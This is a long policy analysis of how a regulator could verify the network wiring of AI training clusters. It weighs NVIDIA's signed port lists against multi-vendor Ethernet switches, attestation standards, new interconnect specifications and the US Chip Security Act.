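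NVIDIA immediately denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the company's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs do not and should not have such features. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that he cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American government plan for encryption hardware with built-in access for the authorities.

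A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains, so it isn't a finding against the company. China may also have had other motives, because the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier.

Fleet Intelligence does not contradict NVIDIA's denial. The operator installs the agent knowingly, and the agent can read data but not change the server's configuration. Still, NVIDIA has moved towards what worried the Chinese regulator. In *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Bloomberg's judgement that the November changes were a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The changes include a new team of former government staff who will work with the American intelligence community. Huang also promises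 in his testimony that "America's national security comes first." These steps would reassure an American regulator but could reasonably worry a Chinese one.

### Would NVIDIA risk it?

Defenders of a single supplier have three replies to the argument. One is that a false endorsement would endanger NVIDIA's whole business for very little gain. At an assumed price of $5 million a rack, the sixteen racks would bring in $80 million, less than a thousandth of NVIDIA's data center revenue in one quarter. During the H20 affair, Chinese experts similarly argued that a proven backdoor would severely damage NVIDIA's business worldwide, as CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports.

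This reply is persuasive against the idea that NVIDIA would lie to please one customer, but less so against a scheme by a few managers who expect not to be caught. Volkswagen also had an enormous business to lose when it installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed it by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company paid more than €30 billion but survived. NVIDIA's concern for its reputation protects against theft and honest mistakes only by making it more careful. Such concern can also lead a company to stay silent afterwards, as it may have at DigiNotar.

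One whistleblower or one teardown could expose the deception if it relied on a hidden cable. Such a cable is easier to prove than a weak cipher, because the technicians who laid it know where it is, and anyone who can photograph it and compare it with the signed lists has the evidence. Crypto AG's customers had nothing as simple to check. But a teardown would show little if the fault were in the firmware, which outsiders struggle to interpret. Even after an exposure, NVIDIA could call a deliberate omission a bug, and outsiders might be unable to prove otherwise.

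No such act by NVIDIA is known, but how much that should reassure a regulator depends on how likely exposure would have been. Suppose a regulator starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a supplier secretly falsifies evidence, and believes that a guilty supplier would have had a 90 percent chance of being exposed by now. By Bayes' rule, a clean record reduces the suspicion to about 0.5 percent. If the regulator puts the chance of exposure at 10 percent instead, the suspicion falls only to about 4.5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but Crypto AG's long survival is a reason not to assume a high chance of exposure. NVIDIA's record also provides no direct evidence about signed port lists, because its switches have never produced them.

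### A domestic regulator and a rival state

The replies mostly hold for an American regulator worried about deliberate deception. It can demand documents from NVIDIA, question its staff under oath, punish the company and hear from whistleblowers. An order from the American government is also a smaller worry, unless an intelligence agency wanted to hide a cluster from the regulator. The remaining risks are theft and mistakes, and legal power over NVIDIA helps with those only after someone has noticed the problem. DigiNotar's false certificate for Google was discovered because Chrome had a separate record to compare it with. The regulator would need a separate record of the cables, which a second switch maker or an occasional inspection could provide.

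A Chinese treaty partner checking an American cluster would be in a much weaker position. The operator, NVIDIA and the American government might all want to hide the same three cables. In that case the operator's help, which is the hardest thing for a thief to get, would be available from the start. China could not compel NVIDIA's engineers to testify, and threatening to stop buying would have little effect because NVIDIA already expects to sell no AI chips there. NVIDIA would still fear losing customers in other countries, and a leak would still be possible, although an American who revealed a secret government programme would risk prison.

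So China would have good reason to reject a topology backed only by NVIDIA's keys, even if NVIDIA had never signed anything false. An American inspector should be just as unwilling to accept Huawei's word about a cluster if Huawei had made every switch in it.

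## Would Ethernet equipment from several makers provide independent witnesses?

The obvious way to avoid depending on one company's keys is to buy part of the network from another company, which Ethernet makes possible. A port list from an Arista or Cisco switch would then be a real check on one from NVIDIA if four claims were true: many firms make Ethernet equipment, their switches can attest to themselves, those switches are at the ends of the links that matter, and switches from different makers fail for different reasons.

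Each claim is partly true. The claim about attestation is the weakest at present, because other switch makers, like NVIDIA, document evidence that covers start-up software but not cables. Where an operator installs each maker's switches matters more than how many makers there are.

### What two brands of switch have in common

Ethernet switches from different brands often contain the same parts, although *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), by people who wrote one of the new Ethernet standards, presents the size of the Ethernet industry as an advantage over InfiniBand.

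| Part | Its job | Typical suppliers | What rival brands often share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chip | Forwards packets and counts them | Broadcom, Marvell, Cisco, NVIDIA | Broadcom's chips, and TSMC as the foundry |
| Box | Houses the parts, and usually gets its identity keys in the factory | Arista, Cisco, Celestica, Accton, NVIDIA | Contract manufacturers |
| Operating system | Sets the routes and answers queries | Arista (EOS), Cisco (NX-OS), NVIDIA (Cumulus Linux), the SONiC project | SONiC, and Linux underneath most of them |
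| Management controller | Restarts the switch and updates its firmware | ASPEED for many of the chips | ASPEED's chips and the open-source OpenBMC firmware |
| Root of trust | Holds the identity key | Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics for TPMs, or Cisco's own module | The same few TPM makers |
| Optical modules | Convert electrical signals to light | InnoLight, Coherent and others | Signal chips from Marvell or Broadcom |

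SONiC is an open-source operating system that Microsoft started and the Linux Foundation now hosts. It runs on chips from all four designers through a common software interface, and each designer supplies the driver for its own chips. So even within a single switch, a list of ports would usually pass through code from more than one party. The driver reports which ports have a live link, and the operating system compiles the list. A fault in either could leave a port off the list.

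Different pairs of switches therefore offer different degrees of protection:

| Switches at the two ends of a link | Chips | Operating systems | Main thing they still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arista with EOS, Celestica with SONiC | Both Broadcom | Different | Broadcom's chip and driver |
| Celestica with SONiC, NVIDIA with SONiC | Broadcom and NVIDIA | Same | SONiC's code |
| Arista with EOS, Cisco with NX-OS and its own chip | Broadcom and Cisco | Different | TSMC and the American government |
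| Two switches with Meta's own software | Broadcom and NVIDIA | Same | Meta |

The last row describes real equipment. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) announced a switch called Minipack3N, which contains NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 chip. Meta's range already included switches with Broadcom's and Cisco's chips, and its own operating system, FBOSS, runs on all of these switches.

This is sensible engineering, because Meta can change chip suppliers without retraining its staff. For a regulator inspecting Meta, it would be worse than a network made entirely by NVIDIA. If a dishonest operator also writes the software that produces the port lists at both ends, the smallest corrupting set is empty, because the operator can falsify both lists without help. FBOSS is open source, so a regulator could review one version, compile it and accept only switches whose measurements match. It would have to repeat the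 review whenever Meta updated the software.

Operators can also undo the benefit of two makers in a simpler way. Most run one controller for all the switches, and if a regulator takes its port lists from that controller, two operating systems are no better than one. To prevent this, each switch has to sign its own list before it reaches the controller.

### What Arista, Cisco and SONiC switches attest

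*RFC 9683*, an IETF document from December 2024 by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, is the main guide to attesting network equipment. It describes how a switch with a TPM can prove its identity and the software it started with. The procedure does not cover connectivity or geographic location, although the document suggests that a switch in a known state is a better basis for evidence about them. The verifier's operator may accept endorsements or reference values from parties other than the manufacturer.

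The document also excludes continuous checks on software that is already running, and it excludes devices that the end user assembles from several companies' hardware and software. Many SONiC switches in large data centers generally fit that second description.

OpenConfig, a group of network operators that writes common interfaces for managing equipment, has turned the idea into a procedure. OpenConfig's *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* divides the certificates among three parties:

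1. The TPM's maker certifies its endorsement key.
2. The switch's maker certifies an attestation key and a device identity key in the same TPM.
3. The switch's owner checks those certificates, then issues its own for the same two keys.

After the third step, the owner can check a switch without contacting its maker. A regulator could take the owner's place and run the certificate authority itself, as it could with NVIDIA's network cards. But the owner has to trust the maker to have set up the TPM properly, which OpenConfig lists as a drawback.

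For switches without a maker's certificates, the procedure tests the TPM's endorsement key instead, much as a regulator could test the TPM in NVIDIA's switch tray. This test doesn't need the maker's signature, but the owner still depends on the maker for a list matching each switch's serial number to its TPM's endorsement key. The maker is also the main source of reference values.

Arista announced support for this procedure in its operating system in April 2026. Arista says elsewhere that its software can use the TPM to record fingerprints of the start-up code and other system components. A separate feature, secure boot, refuses to start an operating system that Arista has not signed. Arista's *Platform Specific Security Features Guide* lists switches on which secure boot is available but off by default, so a regulator would have to require that it be turned on. The procedure is also new.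 Bazel Central Registry's *openconfig_attestz* (2026) lists its interface as version 0.6.18 in October, and a number below 1.0 usually means that developers still expect to make changes.

Cisco relies on its own root of trust. Its Trust Anchor module stores the private key for a certificate that identifies the switch, and Cisco says its start-up checks can stop a switch from booting if they find signs of tampering. Smaller makers offer similar features. For example, Extreme Networks' *Verifying Measured Boot* shows administrators how to display a switch's TPM certificates.

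SONiC is not one company's product. It supports secure boot, but whoever builds the software image chooses the signing key, and a large operator may build its own image.

| Switch | Who certifies the device | Who signs the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Arista with EOS | The TPM's maker and Arista | Arista |
| Cisco with NX-OS | Cisco | Cisco |
| Another maker's box with SONiC | The TPM's maker and the box's maker, if it has a TPM | Whoever built the image, sometimes the operator |

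So an Arista or Cisco switch does bring a second endorser into an NVIDIA cluster, but that endorser vouches for only some of the switch's data. OpenConfig recommends measuring everything from the first instruction to the main file system and excluding data that changes while the switch runs. A switch's list of neighbours changes in this way, so it would not be measured.

OpenConfig's guidance points to a way around this. Where settings differ between devices, it advises owners to measure the software that checks the settings rather than the settings themselves. Similarly, a switch maker could add a port-listing program to its operating system. The TPM would measure the program at start-up, and the program would sign its lists with a key in the TPM.

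The operator administers the switch, and EOS, SONiC and Cumulus Linux all let an administrator work directly in Linux with full privileges. An operator could start the approved software, pass the attestation and then replace the port-listing program while the switch was running. The TPM would still report the original measurements. To prevent this, the maker would have to put the program somewhere an administrator can't change it, such as a separate processor or the switching chip's firmware. Until a maker does so, an operator may be able to falsify the list without help from anyone at any company, so the number of companies certifying the switches makes little difference.

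### How a switch identifies its neighbours

A port-listing program would depend on what a switch records about its neighbours, and almost all of that information comes from the neighbours themselves.

The most direct source is the Link Layer Discovery Protocol, or LLDP. By default, each port sends a message every 30 seconds with the device's identifier, the port's identifier and how many seconds the information is valid. The device at the other end stores this information. Ordinary switches do not pass these messages on, so a stored entry normally describes whatever is at the far end of the cable. But the messages are unsigned, so any computer can send one under any name. An administrator can also turn LLDP off on a port with a single command.

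| Source | What it shows | How an operator could defeat it | Does it authenticate the neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLDP | The neighbour's name and port | Turn it off, or send a false name | No |
| Address table | Hardware addresses that have sent traffic through a port | Change the addresses | No |
| Routing sessions | Neighbouring switches that exchange routes | Set the routes by hand | Sometimes, with a password the operator chooses |
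| Port status and counters | Whether a link is live, and how much traffic it has carried | Alter the software that reads them | No |
| Optical module | The local module's serial number and the strength of the incoming light | Reprogram the module | No |

Address tables are less useful in AI clusters than in offices. Large clusters usually route traffic at every switch, so a switch records only the hardware address of the next device, not those of the servers beyond it. If its routing table contained addresses from the other half of the sixteen racks, that would be suspicious, but an operator can disguise addresses by wrapping one packet inside another.

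Port status is the hardest of these to fake from outside the switch. If a cable carries data, the chip at each end must register a live link, whatever name the neighbouring device reports. Accounting for every port depends on this link record. A regulator should therefore ask for port status first and treat LLDP names as labels for an inspector to check.

Traffic counters seem good for establishing that a port is in use but poor for detecting a port missing from the list. If data leaked out of one half of the cluster, its switches would receive more bytes from the GPUs than they sent back. But training partners exchange gradients in both directions. By the figures Scher and Thiergart derived, each half would send about 131 gigabytes per second through the hidden cables and receive the same amount, so the totals would still balance. Even if the operator sent data only one way, the imbalance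 would be less than half a percent of the 28,800 gigabytes per second that 576 ports of 400 gigabits can carry. The conclusion about counters is an inference from this example.

Existing technology lets neighbouring network devices authenticate each other. The MACsec standard encrypts a single Ethernet link, and the devices at each end can identify themselves with certificates before encryption starts. Fedorkow and colleagues also allow for network devices to verify one another directly instead of reporting to a central service. A switch could combine the two by requiring attestation from the device at the other end of each cable and recording the result. Currently, operators set up MACsec with their own keys, which protects them from intruders but does not help a regulator.

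### Counting the links with two endorsers

If makers solved these problems and every switch and network card signed a reliable list of its live ports, how many links would have a different company vouching for each end?

Answering this requires a specific network design for the sixteen racks. Broadcom (2026) lists its Tomahawk 6 chip with up to 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second, which is enough capacity for 256 ports at 400. Each rack gets one switch built on this chip, called a leaf. The leaf has 72 links down to the rack's GPUs and 72 up to a second tier of switches, called spines, so the network is non-blocking, meaning every GPU can send at full speed at once. Each half has eight leaves and needs three spines, with 24 links from every leaf to every spine.

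The two halves together have 22 switches and 2,304 declared links: 1,152 between GPUs' network cards and leaves, and 1,152 between leaves and spines. The switches also have 2,176 unused ports. Three hidden cables directly between the halves would use six of them.

In every design below, NVIDIA makes the network cards. The last column assumes that the operator hides its cables where the fewest endorsers would notice them.

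| Who makes the switches | Card-to-leaf links with two endorsers | Leaf-to-spine links with two endorsers | Share of declared links | Endorsers on the easiest hidden link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA makes all | 0 | 0 | 0% | One |
| Arista makes all | 1,152 | 0 | 50% | One |
| Arista makes the leaves, NVIDIA the spines | 1,152 | 1,152 | 100% | One |
| NVIDIA equips one half, Arista the other | 576 | 0 | 25% | Two |
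| A different maker for each tier in each half, with no NVIDIA leaves | 1,152 | 1,152 | 100% | Two |

Replacing all of NVIDIA's switches with Arista's would let a second company's equipment confirm the cables between network cards and switches. Only one company's equipment could confirm the cables between switches, as before, but that company would be Arista instead of NVIDIA.

If NVIDIA supplies the spine switches and Arista supplies the leaf switches, every declared link has two endorsers. But the operator can add a hidden link between two spines or between two leaves, and that link would have only one endorser.

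Giving each half its own maker produces two endorsers on only a quarter of the declared links, but it is the cheapest arrangement that covers every possible cable between the halves. The share of links with two endorsers is therefore the wrong target, though a regulator might naturally write it into a rule. It measures how well the network confirms the cables the operator has already declared.

Extending the arrangement by halves to a site with five declared clusters would require five makers, one for each cluster, if the regulator wants two endorsers on every cable between clusters. The market could perhaps supply five brands, but not five designers of fast switching chips with five separate foundries. The regulator would also have to impose the rule before the operator bought its switches. At an existing site, it can only work with the switches already installed.

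Nor would adding Cisco to NVIDIA and Arista bring in a second government, because it is American too.

### Links that Ethernet switches can't detect

The count of 2,304 Ethernet links leaves out the NVLink connections inside the racks. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has 18 of these, so the sixteen racks have 20,736, nine times the number of Ethernet links. Every NVLink connection has NVIDIA devices at both ends.

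This matters less for a limit on cluster size than it might seem from the numbers, because the regulator already assumes that all 72 GPUs in a rack work together and gains little from an independent check on how they are connected. NVLink cables between racks would be the danger. They are feasible, because NVIDIA has designed a GB200 version that uses them to join two smaller racks. One NVLink connection of that generation carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, the same as a 400-gigabit Ethernet cable. If an operator could connect a rack in one half to a neighbouring rack in the other, three NVLink connections would carry as much as the three hidden Ethernet cables, and no Ethernet switch would register them. The standard 72-GPU rack uses a fixed internal cable assembly, so connecting racks this way would take modified equipment that an inspector could recognise.

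Management networks are a more ordinary gap. Nearly every server and switch has a slow extra port for administration. NVIDIA explicitly excludes the network connecting these ports from the topology reports it specifies for cloud operators, which makes sense for scheduling jobs. But a typical management link runs at 1 gigabit per second, and Scher and Thiergart's figure for training with heavy compression is about 105 megabits per second. A management network that spans both halves could carry that using about a tenth of one link's capacity. A regulator would need the management switches on the port lists as well, and they are often cheap models with no root of trust.

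### Ultra Ethernet, UALink and ESUN

Three recent specifications are meant to make AI networks less dependent on one supplier. Ultra Ethernet began as a standard for the scale-out network between servers. UALink and ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) are for the scale-up network between nearby accelerators, where NVLink dominates. All three would make it easier to use equipment from different companies at the two ends of a link, but their security features protect traffic and do not record cabling.

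#### Ultra Ethernet

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium released version 1.0 in June 2025 and corrected it three times by July 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* that version 1.1 followed on 12 October. The new version adds a mode for short links between accelerators.

Ultra Ethernet uses the same cables, optical modules and switch ports as ordinary Ethernet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ultra Ethernet*. Much of what is new is in the network card. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) gives each packet a value that switches can use to spread traffic over many paths. NVIDIA's system relies on its own cards and switches working together to do this, so an operator using Ultra Ethernet could mix suppliers with less loss of speed. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium lists a Broadcom network card, Thor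 Ultra, as fully compliant.

The specification groups devices into "secure domains" with shared rules for encryption keys, key lifetimes and protection against replayed packets. A regulator might put each half of the sixteen racks in its own domain and control which devices join. The cards in one half could then not decrypt traffic from the other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a similar control over encryption keys. Using secure domains this way is an inference, and it would work only if the operator could not turn the encryption off or send the same data by another protocol.

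Kerner also lists arithmetic inside the switches among the improvements in version 1.1, and some NVIDIA switches can already do this. As more makers adopt it, fewer network cards will receive packets that could reveal a hidden link between switches.

#### UALink

UALink joins up to 1,024 accelerators over as many as four racks, with cables under four metres long, according to the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025). Its security feature encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators. The feature is meant to protect against a "physical adversary", including one who has placed a device on the network, as quoted in GIXtools' *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification*.

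That is close to what a regulator wants, because an undeclared device could not read the traffic or join in without valid keys. But the feature protects the customer whose job is running. In the sixteen racks, that customer is the operator, who would willingly give keys to the other half.

UALink also lets a switch divide one group of accelerators into isolated "virtual pods", according to Tom's Hardware's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs*. An operator could declare two pods, pass a cable inspection and later merge the pods by changing the switch's settings. A topology witness for UALink would therefore have to sign those settings as well as the port list.

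UALink 2.0 came out in April 2026. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026) reports that it adds central management and arithmetic inside the network. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA’s Grip on AI Interconnects* notes that no version 1.0 hardware had reached the market by then. The consortium's programmes for testing whether products work together were also still plans, according to StorageNewsletter.

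#### ESUN

The Open Compute Project released ESUN 1.0 in February 2026. Arista's *The Sun Rises on Scale-Up Ethernet* names twelve founding companies, including AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's membership doesn't mean it will replace NVLink in its own racks.

The ESUN specification shortens packets for use over short distances. Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026) explains that ESUN drops the internet address that Ethernet packets in AI clusters usually carry, because a small network with a fixed layout does not need routing. This could make monitoring slightly harder, since a recorded packet would no longer contain an address meaningful outside its own group. ESUN's designers concentrated on speed and reliability, and Broadcom lists encryption among the features that each accelerator's designer can add in its own way.

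Arista describes scale-up networks as having a single hop, which means that each accelerator connects directly to a switch and no switch connects to another. This layout is ESUN's most useful feature for a regulator, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. If AMD accelerators use Arista switches, every legitimate link has two endorsers, AMD at one end and Arista at the other. A live port that connects to another switch breaks this pattern and is worth inspecting. Cooney reports that Arista's October 2026 rack designs use ESUN inside the rack and Ethernet with Ultra Ethernet features between racks, so buyers may soon be able to choose such a system.

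| Specification | Latest version | What its security covers | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra Ethernet | 1.1, October 2026 | Traffic between members of a secure domain | Compliant network cards exist |
| UALink | 2.0, April 2026 | Traffic between accelerators | No version 1.0 hardware on sale when 2.0 came out |
| ESUN | 1.0, February 2026 | Left largely to accelerator designers | Rack designs from Arista |

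The largest operators don't always wait for a common standard. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, August 2026) presents a protocol that Meta designed for its own AI clusters. Even if a regulator wrote a port-list format into Ultra Ethernet, the biggest clusters might use a different protocol.

### What mixing costs

Companies already train large models on mixed networks. In 2024 Meta described two clusters of 24,576 NVIDIA GPUs each. One used NVIDIA's InfiniBand, and the other used Ethernet, with Arista switches in the upper tier and switches of Meta's own design in the racks. Meta said that it had used both for large models without network bottlenecks and that it was training Llama 3 on the Ethernet cluster. Both tiers of the Ethernet network contained Broadcom switching chips, so the two brands of switch shared one chip designer. Meta has since announced an all-Ethernet design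 for its largest clusters, including Prometheus.

NVIDIA's estimate of the performance lost by leaving its system is much higher. In October 2024 it said that its Spectrum-X Ethernet achieved 95 percent of the possible data throughput in Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and that standard Ethernet would achieve only 60 percent. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* also says that standard Ethernet performs far worse unless someone puts a lot of proprietary work into it.

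Lost throughput slows training by a smaller proportion, because a cluster spends only part of its time waiting for the network. Suppose that part is a fifth. If throughput fell from 95 to 60 percent, the waiting would take 1.58 times as long, and the whole job would take about 12 percent longer. That is a serious cost on a cluster worth billions of dollars, but NVIDIA's comparison is with an untuned network, and an operator like Meta, which tunes its own, would probably lose much less. IETF's *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), still a draft in July, may provide an independent answer, because it sets out tests that anyone could repeat on any maker's equipment.

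The drawbacks of mixing makers also depend on how the operator arranges the switches. If the leaf switches come from one maker and the spine switches from another, traffic between racks passes through both, and any feature that needs them to work together may stop working. If each half has its own maker, this problem doesn't arise, because the halves are not supposed to be connected. The operator would lose speed only in the half without NVIDIA's switches, and would pay for a second set of spare parts and for staff who know both systems.

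## The case for one accountable supplier

A regulator might prefer an all-NVIDIA network to a mixed one because a single company would have to answer for every switch's port list. Nobody has published this argument about how clusters are wired, so the version here borrows from law, ethics and engineering in other fields. A government can compel one firm more easily than several. When several firms' devices disagree, each firm can blame another, and the tools for combining their evidence are immature. A regulator may therefore get better evidence from one supplier with a great deal to lose than from several that share the blame.

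### One firm to license, audit and order

It is largely true that a single supplier is easier to compel. Suppose the regulator of the sixteen racks discovers that the switches omit ports from their reports in some unusual mode. If NVIDIA made all the switches, the regulator sends it one order. NVIDIA then writes a patch and publishes a new reference value, which lets the regulator reject any switch still running the old firmware. If Arista made half the switches, the regulator also has to find out whether Arista's code has the same fault, and whether Arista or its chip supplier, Broadcom, should fix it.

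Regulators also have few staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a bill on tracking exported AI chips would create enough extra work for ten full-time employees at BIS, the export-control agency, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could learn one company's firmware well but would struggle to do the same for five companies.

A dominant supplier can also impose rules on customers whom a government can't easily reach, as NVIDIA plans to do with Fleet Intelligence outside the United States.

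But this reach means one bad patch can do damage everywhere. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A faulty NVIDIA update could corrupt the port lists at both ends of every link.

### Who answers when two switches disagree

Suppose an Arista switch lists a live link to port 30 of an NVIDIA switch, but the NVIDIA switch lists port 30 as empty. NVIDIA can suggest that Arista's software is reporting an old connection. Arista can point to NVIDIA's firmware or Broadcom's driver, and the operator can blame a technician. Each company has a reason to stop investigating once it has cleared itself.

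The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the easy answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group.

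Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One barrier to accountability is that many people, and often several companies, write the parts of one program. Nissenbaum named three others: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer itself, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness.

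Both works support the worry about several suppliers, but neither shows that a single supplier would remove it. Thompson was writing about officials within one government. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, was responsible for both the machine and its software, and it repeatedly told hospitals that such overdoses were impossible. If a port were missing from an NVIDIA list, the regulator would know which company to fine, but not what had gone wrong or whether the cause lay with a chip designer, a firmware team or a release manager.

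The regulator also doesn't have to divide the blame between NVIDIA and Arista before it acts, because the limit of 1,000 GPUs applies to the operator. If one list shows a link between the two halves and the other doesn't, an inspector can check port 30 in person. Blame matters later, when someone has to repair the faulty switch. The regulator could settle that in advance by making one company, perhaps the contractor that builds the network, liable for every port list, as a builder is for the work of subcontractors.

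Using several makers would still produce more disagreements, many of them false alarms. But if NVIDIA had made both switches, the same fault might have removed the link from both lists, and then no inspector would have gone to port 30.

### Combining evidence from several makers

Statements by NVIDIA's own staff support the engineering part of the argument. For their conference talk in June 2026, Nertney and Gilson listed two problems besides the difficulty of binding separate devices together: different makers implement attestation inconsistently, and there are gaps in the standards for attestation policy (the rules that turn signed evidence into a pass or a fail).

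If makers present their evidence inconsistently, checking the sixteen racks would probably require special code for each maker, and a mismatch might come from a formatting quirk rather than a hidden cable. Without a common policy standard, the regulator would also have to set its own pass mark for each maker, such as how old a switch's firmware may be. An operator could then buy the switches with the easier test. Binding is also harder when no single factory assembles all the parts and records which keys belong together.

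NVIDIA has a commercial interest in people believing that mixed systems are difficult, but its engineers were describing problems that affect NVIDIA too. Binding is a challenge even in a Vera Rubin rack, where NVIDIA designed all the main chips. A single supplier may find binding easier, but still has to solve the problem.

A regulator may not need joint attestation. It could check each switch against the certificates and reference values from that switch's maker, then compare the port lists itself. The makers would still have to agree on how to name a port and what counts as a live link, but that is a much smaller task than agreeing on a shared verdict. The state of the standards in 2026 would probably delay a mixed network, but that is a weak reason to rule one out.

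### The Chip Security Act

Export law already works through the supplier. Companies need a licence from BIS to export advanced AI chips, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that applications carry no presumption of approval. The government can therefore attach conditions that a company must meet to sell abroad.

The Chip Security Act, the bill behind the estimate of ten staff, would add to those conditions. It is meant to stop smugglers from diverting chips to China and other countries of concern. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

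#### Its status in December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by only 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

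House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the final text was due within days. McGuire thinks Congress is likely to pass the chip measures by the end of the year. As of 5 December, the act was not yet law. The details here come from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House bill in June, and the final wording may differ.

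#### Whom it binds and what counts

Huizenga's version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for each advanced data center chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The duty would fall mainly on exporters, but other companies that make, sell or move the chips would have to give the department information when it asks. A company that designs chips, such as NVIDIA, could have to add mechanisms, but one that only fabricates them, such as TSMC, would not.

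Any of these could count as a mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site.
- Periodic attestations by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. Here "attestation" means a company's declaration, not a device's signature.
- Location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server.
- Other methods that the department considers able to show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

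The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and two other conditions held.

| Step | Deadline | If the president signs in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
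| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | One year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Decision to require stronger mechanisms | Two years after that assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises these deadlines, noting that the 2025 version of the bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise but rightly notes that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

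A smaller change of wording may matter more for the single-supplier argument, because a government that works through a supplier depends on it to report problems. The March version that Rehman quotes requires the department to make companies report chips that fail a check. Under Huizenga's June version, the rule "may" include this duty but does not have to.

#### The industry's objections

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, lists the industry's main objections to tracking: it could create security holes, expose customers' data, be technically infeasible, make American chips less competitive, or be impossible in data centers with no outside connection. The group replies that the bill bars the department from requiring kill switches, that a software update is enough for location checks, and that sites without a connection could use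 audits instead.

Of the objections to the bill, feasibility is the one outsiders most need the supplier's help to judge. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has described NVIDIA's reaction in private technical talks as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not answer questions about Foster's account. If his account is right, NVIDIA, the company best placed to settle the question, let its trade association publicly doubt requirements that it had privately told a lawmaker it could meet.

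#### Location, not topology

The act concerns where chips are and whether someone has diverted them, not how they are connected. Huizenga's version excludes network switch chips by name. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States, so the operator of the sixteen racks would have no duties under it if they were in Ohio. If the racks were in Malaysia, all 1,152 GPUs would be at the declared address and would pass, however they were cabled together.

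Under one optional provision, the department could record each exported chip's location and current user, which could still help a later agreement on cluster size. Rehman argues that these records should be compulsory because they could help verify a treaty. They would give inspectors an initial list of chips but no information about how the chips are linked.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund explains that under the 2025 version, companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. As the group says, this protects privacy, but it also means that companies that profit from selling chips would be the first to judge the evidence. American aviation has relied on a similar arrangement for decades.

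### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. By the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, supervised by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. The FAA knew which company was accountable for a Boeing aircraft, and it could withdraw that company's authority or ground its fleet.

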